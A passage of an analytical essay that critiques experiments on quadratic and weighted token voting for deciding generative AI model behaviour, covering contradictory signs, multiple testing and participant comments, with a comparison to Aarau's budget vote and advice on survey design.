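The two experiments' results are more consistent for political equality. Quadratic voting raised this rating relative to weighted voting in both, and combining the estimates gives an increase of about 0.3 points, with a P-value of about 0.007.

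### Numbers that contradict the text

In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues write that people found the process better at maintaining order under quadratic voting and with equal budgets, but the differences they report are −0.33 and −0.31, which would normally mean that people found it worse. They also write that equal budgets made the process feel more decisive, but the difference they report is again negative, at −0.43.

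The wording of the questions may explain this. The grant report gives one statement as "The decision-making process was decisive", but the survey printed with the debate study has "indecisive". If participants in both experiments saw "indecisive", a negative number would mean they found the process more decisive, as the researchers say. The statement about order may have had a similar problem. The World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, uses closely related statements, including criticisms of democracy as indecisive and as bad at maintaining order.

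But the 2026 paper reports an average of 4.12 for decisiveness with an equal budget and treats it as a high score. If the statement used the word "indecisive", the researchers must have reversed the answers before calculating the average but not before testing the difference.

A similar contradiction affects one of the debate study's main claims. Sharma and colleagues write that quadratic voting and equal budgets made people less worried about unexpected outcomes. They report +0.48 for quadratic voting, +0.40 for an equal budget and +1.15 for the interaction. Together, these figures imply that quadratic voting raised the rating by about one point with an equal budget and hardly changed it with a 20/80 budget.

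In the image-bias experiment, a higher rating on this question meant more worry, and the figure for an equal budget was −0.97. If the debate study used the same question and scoring, participants with quadratic voting and an equal budget were the most worried. The researchers may have reversed the scores so that a higher number meant less worry, but they do not say so when they report the results, so the direction of this effect is unclear until they publish the scoring.

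### How much could be chance

The image-bias survey had 23 ratings, 13 for statements and ten for V-Dem categories. If the researchers tested each one for an effect of the voting rule, an effect of the budget and an interaction, they ran 69 tests. The paper reports ten P-values below 0.05, while about three would be expected by chance in 69 tests if neither the voting rule nor the budget had any effect.

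Some of the ten are therefore probably real, and the P-values help to show which. A simple way to correct for 23 tests is to divide 0.05 by 23, which lowers the significance threshold to about 0.002. Three effects of the equal budget meet this threshold, those on decisiveness, unexpected outcomes and electoral democracy. No effect of quadratic voting does, including the one on fairness. The P-value of the interaction for having a voice is just above the threshold.

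The 95% confidence interval for the fairness estimate runs from about 0.02 to 0.76 points, so the true difference could be almost nothing or quite large. The lower ratings for participatory democracy and civil liberties are just as uncertain. Since the evidence for quadratic voting's favorable and unfavorable results is about equally strong, it would be wrong to accept only the favorable ones.

The 2026 paper also reports the same differences as the grant report, to four decimal places, despite having six fewer participants. Removing six people would normally change at least some of the figures slightly. For political equality, the P-value changes from 0.068 to 0.058 even though the difference is the same, so one of the P-values may be a typing error.

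Ratings also varied with participants' existing attitudes. In the debate study, people who trusted AI companies more tended to rate the process higher on deliberative democracy, with a correlation of 0.44. Random assignment should spread these people evenly across the conditions, but it can easily fail when some groups have fewer than 30 people.

### What participants said

Many participants praised being able to divide their tokens. One in the image-bias experiment said it helped them consider "the strengths and weaknesses of each presented option". Another, in the debate study, liked showing how much each option mattered without sacrificing one for another. Both comments apply equally well to weighted voting, because people divide their tokens under either rule.

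Each participant used only one of the voting rules, so those who called quadratic voting fair were comparing it with votes they remembered from elsewhere. One debate participant compared the process with US elections, complaining that a vote counts for less in a state with more people. Such comments suggest that people may prefer token voting to the elections they know, but they can't show whether people prefer quadratic to weighted voting.

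One participant singled out the square root, explaining that someone with more tokens would not get proportionally more votes. Sharma and colleagues use this comment to support their finding about quadratic voting with an equal budget, even though everyone has the same number of tokens in that case.

The exact wording of the quotations calls for some caution because it sometimes differs between the 2026 paper and the grant report. The 2026 paper quotes the participant as saying that quadratic voting treated everyone equally and gave no one special influence. What appears to be the same comment in the grant report lacks that sentence and ends differently. Other quotations also differ between the two publications. The researchers may have shortened or reworded them to protect people's privacy.

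#### Differences between parties

In the debate study, Republicans agreed more strongly than Democrats that they could help shape generative AI through the process, by 0.52 points (P = 0.007). In their written answers, Democrats tended to emphasize ease of use and empowerment, and some called quadratic voting fair. Republicans were more interested in flexible ways of distributing power and in putting numbers on their opinions. Some Republicans and independents worried that the system was too complex or open to outside influence.

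The researchers warn against reading these comments as evidence of broader political divisions, because few people made each comment. Only about 25 participants were Republicans.

#### Doubts about the developers

Some participants liked the vote but doubted that it would change anything. A blind participant was skeptical that developers would do the right thing, because they might find it "too much work to meet the needs of disabled people". The participant also mentioned commercial pressure and lack of time. Participants in the debate study were unsure how far companies would carry out the decision or keep the public informed. Some wanted government guidelines and proof that companies had complied.

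These doubts were reasonable, because nobody had promised to act on the result. The survey also had a gap, because a participant could rate the voting rule as fair and still think the whole exercise was pointless, which the rating would not show.

### Liking a process and being protected by it

Participants can feel influential even when the option they favour doesn't win. In the debate study, Republicans felt more able to shape AI than Democrats did, yet they leaned towards the feedback loop, which never came higher than third in average token share. Their rating may have reflected the novelty of being asked, or a belief that the process would work better in future.

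People can also misunderstand how a voting rule works. One participant in the image-bias experiment said that quadratic voting "allows the minority to receive points", but weighted voting does too, and under either rule the minority can receive points and still lose.

Conversely, a rule could protect blind users well but get low ratings from sighted voters who were annoyed at losing. An organizer who looked only at the average rating might then think the best rule for blind users was the worst.

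An average can also hide an unhappy minority. Suppose 320 sighted voters give a rule an average of 4.5 for fairness, while 80 blind voters give it 3.0. The overall average is 4.2, higher than the 4.14 that Inclusive.AI's participants gave their voting methods for including their voice. The organizer could report a success even though the blind voters, whom the rule affects most, were only neutral on average.

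In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues say their results indicate that this kind of voting can increase satisfaction and equity compared with leaving decisions to AI companies. The experiments had no condition in which a company decided alone, so the ratings can't support this claim. People very likely prefer having some say to having none, but how strongly is unknown, and a vote that companies ignore might leave people less satisfied than no vote at all.

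### Fairness ratings in Aarau

Aarau's budget vote is a useful comparison because residents were deciding how to spend real money. Pournaras describes surveys with 3,593 respondents before the vote and 808 after it. The researchers linked people's answers across the stages and compared the actual result with what would have happened if the city had funded the most popular projects first.

According to Pournaras, 26% more people preferred the new voting methods after the vote than before it, and 44% more found them fairer. He reports that even people whose preferred projects lost came to see the methods as fairer, and that this shift was linked to altruism and willingness to compromise. Asking the losers whether a method is fair is a much harder test than asking everyone, since winners have an obvious reason to like it.

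But losing in Aarau was different from losing a vote on how an AI model behaves. The method of equal shares replaced two expensive projects with 12 cheaper ones, and the share of voters with satisfied preferences rose from 50% to 75%. Many people who lost their favorite project probably still got another one they had voted for. If a model stops describing faces, a blind user who voted against the change gets nothing else in return.

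The increase may not be due to the voting method alone, either. Everyone in Aarau used the new method, so there was no comparison group. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), which describes the laboratory experiment behind the city's choice of method, reports that Aarau's website explained the method before the vote and afterwards showed how the money was divided between districts. These explanations could have made people more favorable. The second survey also had less than a quarter as many respondents as the first, and those who stayed may have been the most enthusiastic.

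Aarau's vote was not quadratic, so these ratings are only indirect evidence about quadratic voting. Pournaras argues that the counting method has to represent people proportionally, even when the ballot lets them express their preferences in more detail. Inclusive.AI gave participants a detailed ballot but set up their votes to pick one winner.

Researchers sometimes call a result fair without asking participants whether they found it fair. *Generative AI voting* (2026), for example, describes more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 elections and concludes that equal shares produces fairer outcomes. That conclusion is about the results of the count. The fairness of the results and participants' views of the vote's fairness both matter, and an organizer should measure them separately.

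### Designing a better survey

An organizer should choose one main question before the vote and publish it with the plan for analyzing the answers. For a vote meant to protect minorities, a good choice would be whether participants agree that "this rule gave enough influence to those the decision affects most". Other questions can be useful, but the organizer should report the results of all of them, including those that show no difference.

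The number of participants should depend on how small a difference the organizer wants to detect. If answers have a standard deviation of one point, a survey needs about 100 people under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 points. Estimates from small studies are often too high, so it would be safer to plan for half that difference, which requires about 400 people under each rule. The sample should include enough members of the affected minority to analyze them separately, even if that means recruiting more of them than their share of the population.

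Every survey question should apply to the vote participants just took part in. The survey could ask whether the majority was able to ignore people who had more to lose, instead of asking about liberal democracy. It should include both positive and negative statements, because some people agree with almost anything. The organizer should publish the exact wording and say which answers were reversed in scoring.

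The survey should also check that participants understood the rule. For quadratic voting, it could ask how many votes an option gets if someone puts 25 tokens on it. Someone who answers 25 instead of five has probably rated a different rule from the one they used. The organizer should keep these participants in the main analysis, since real voters misunderstand rules too, but also report their ratings separately.

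People tend to judge a rule by whether they won, so participants could rate it once after voting and again after learning the result. The organizer could then compare winners and losers, both among affected people and among everyone else. The ratings from affected people who lost would be the most informative, because if they still say the rule gave them a fair chance, that is better evidence than any overall average.

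To compare the rules directly, the organizer could have each person use both quadratic and weighted voting on similar questions, with half the participants starting with each rule. Participants would then choose which rule to use for a final vote with real consequences. If they chose before knowing the question, they would find it harder to pick the rule that favors their own side. The options should include one-person-one-vote, so that people can reject token voting.

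Finally, the organizer should ask separately whether people expect the developer to act on the result, and survey them again a few months later. By then, blind users would know whether the model still described faces and could say whether the vote had made a difference to them.
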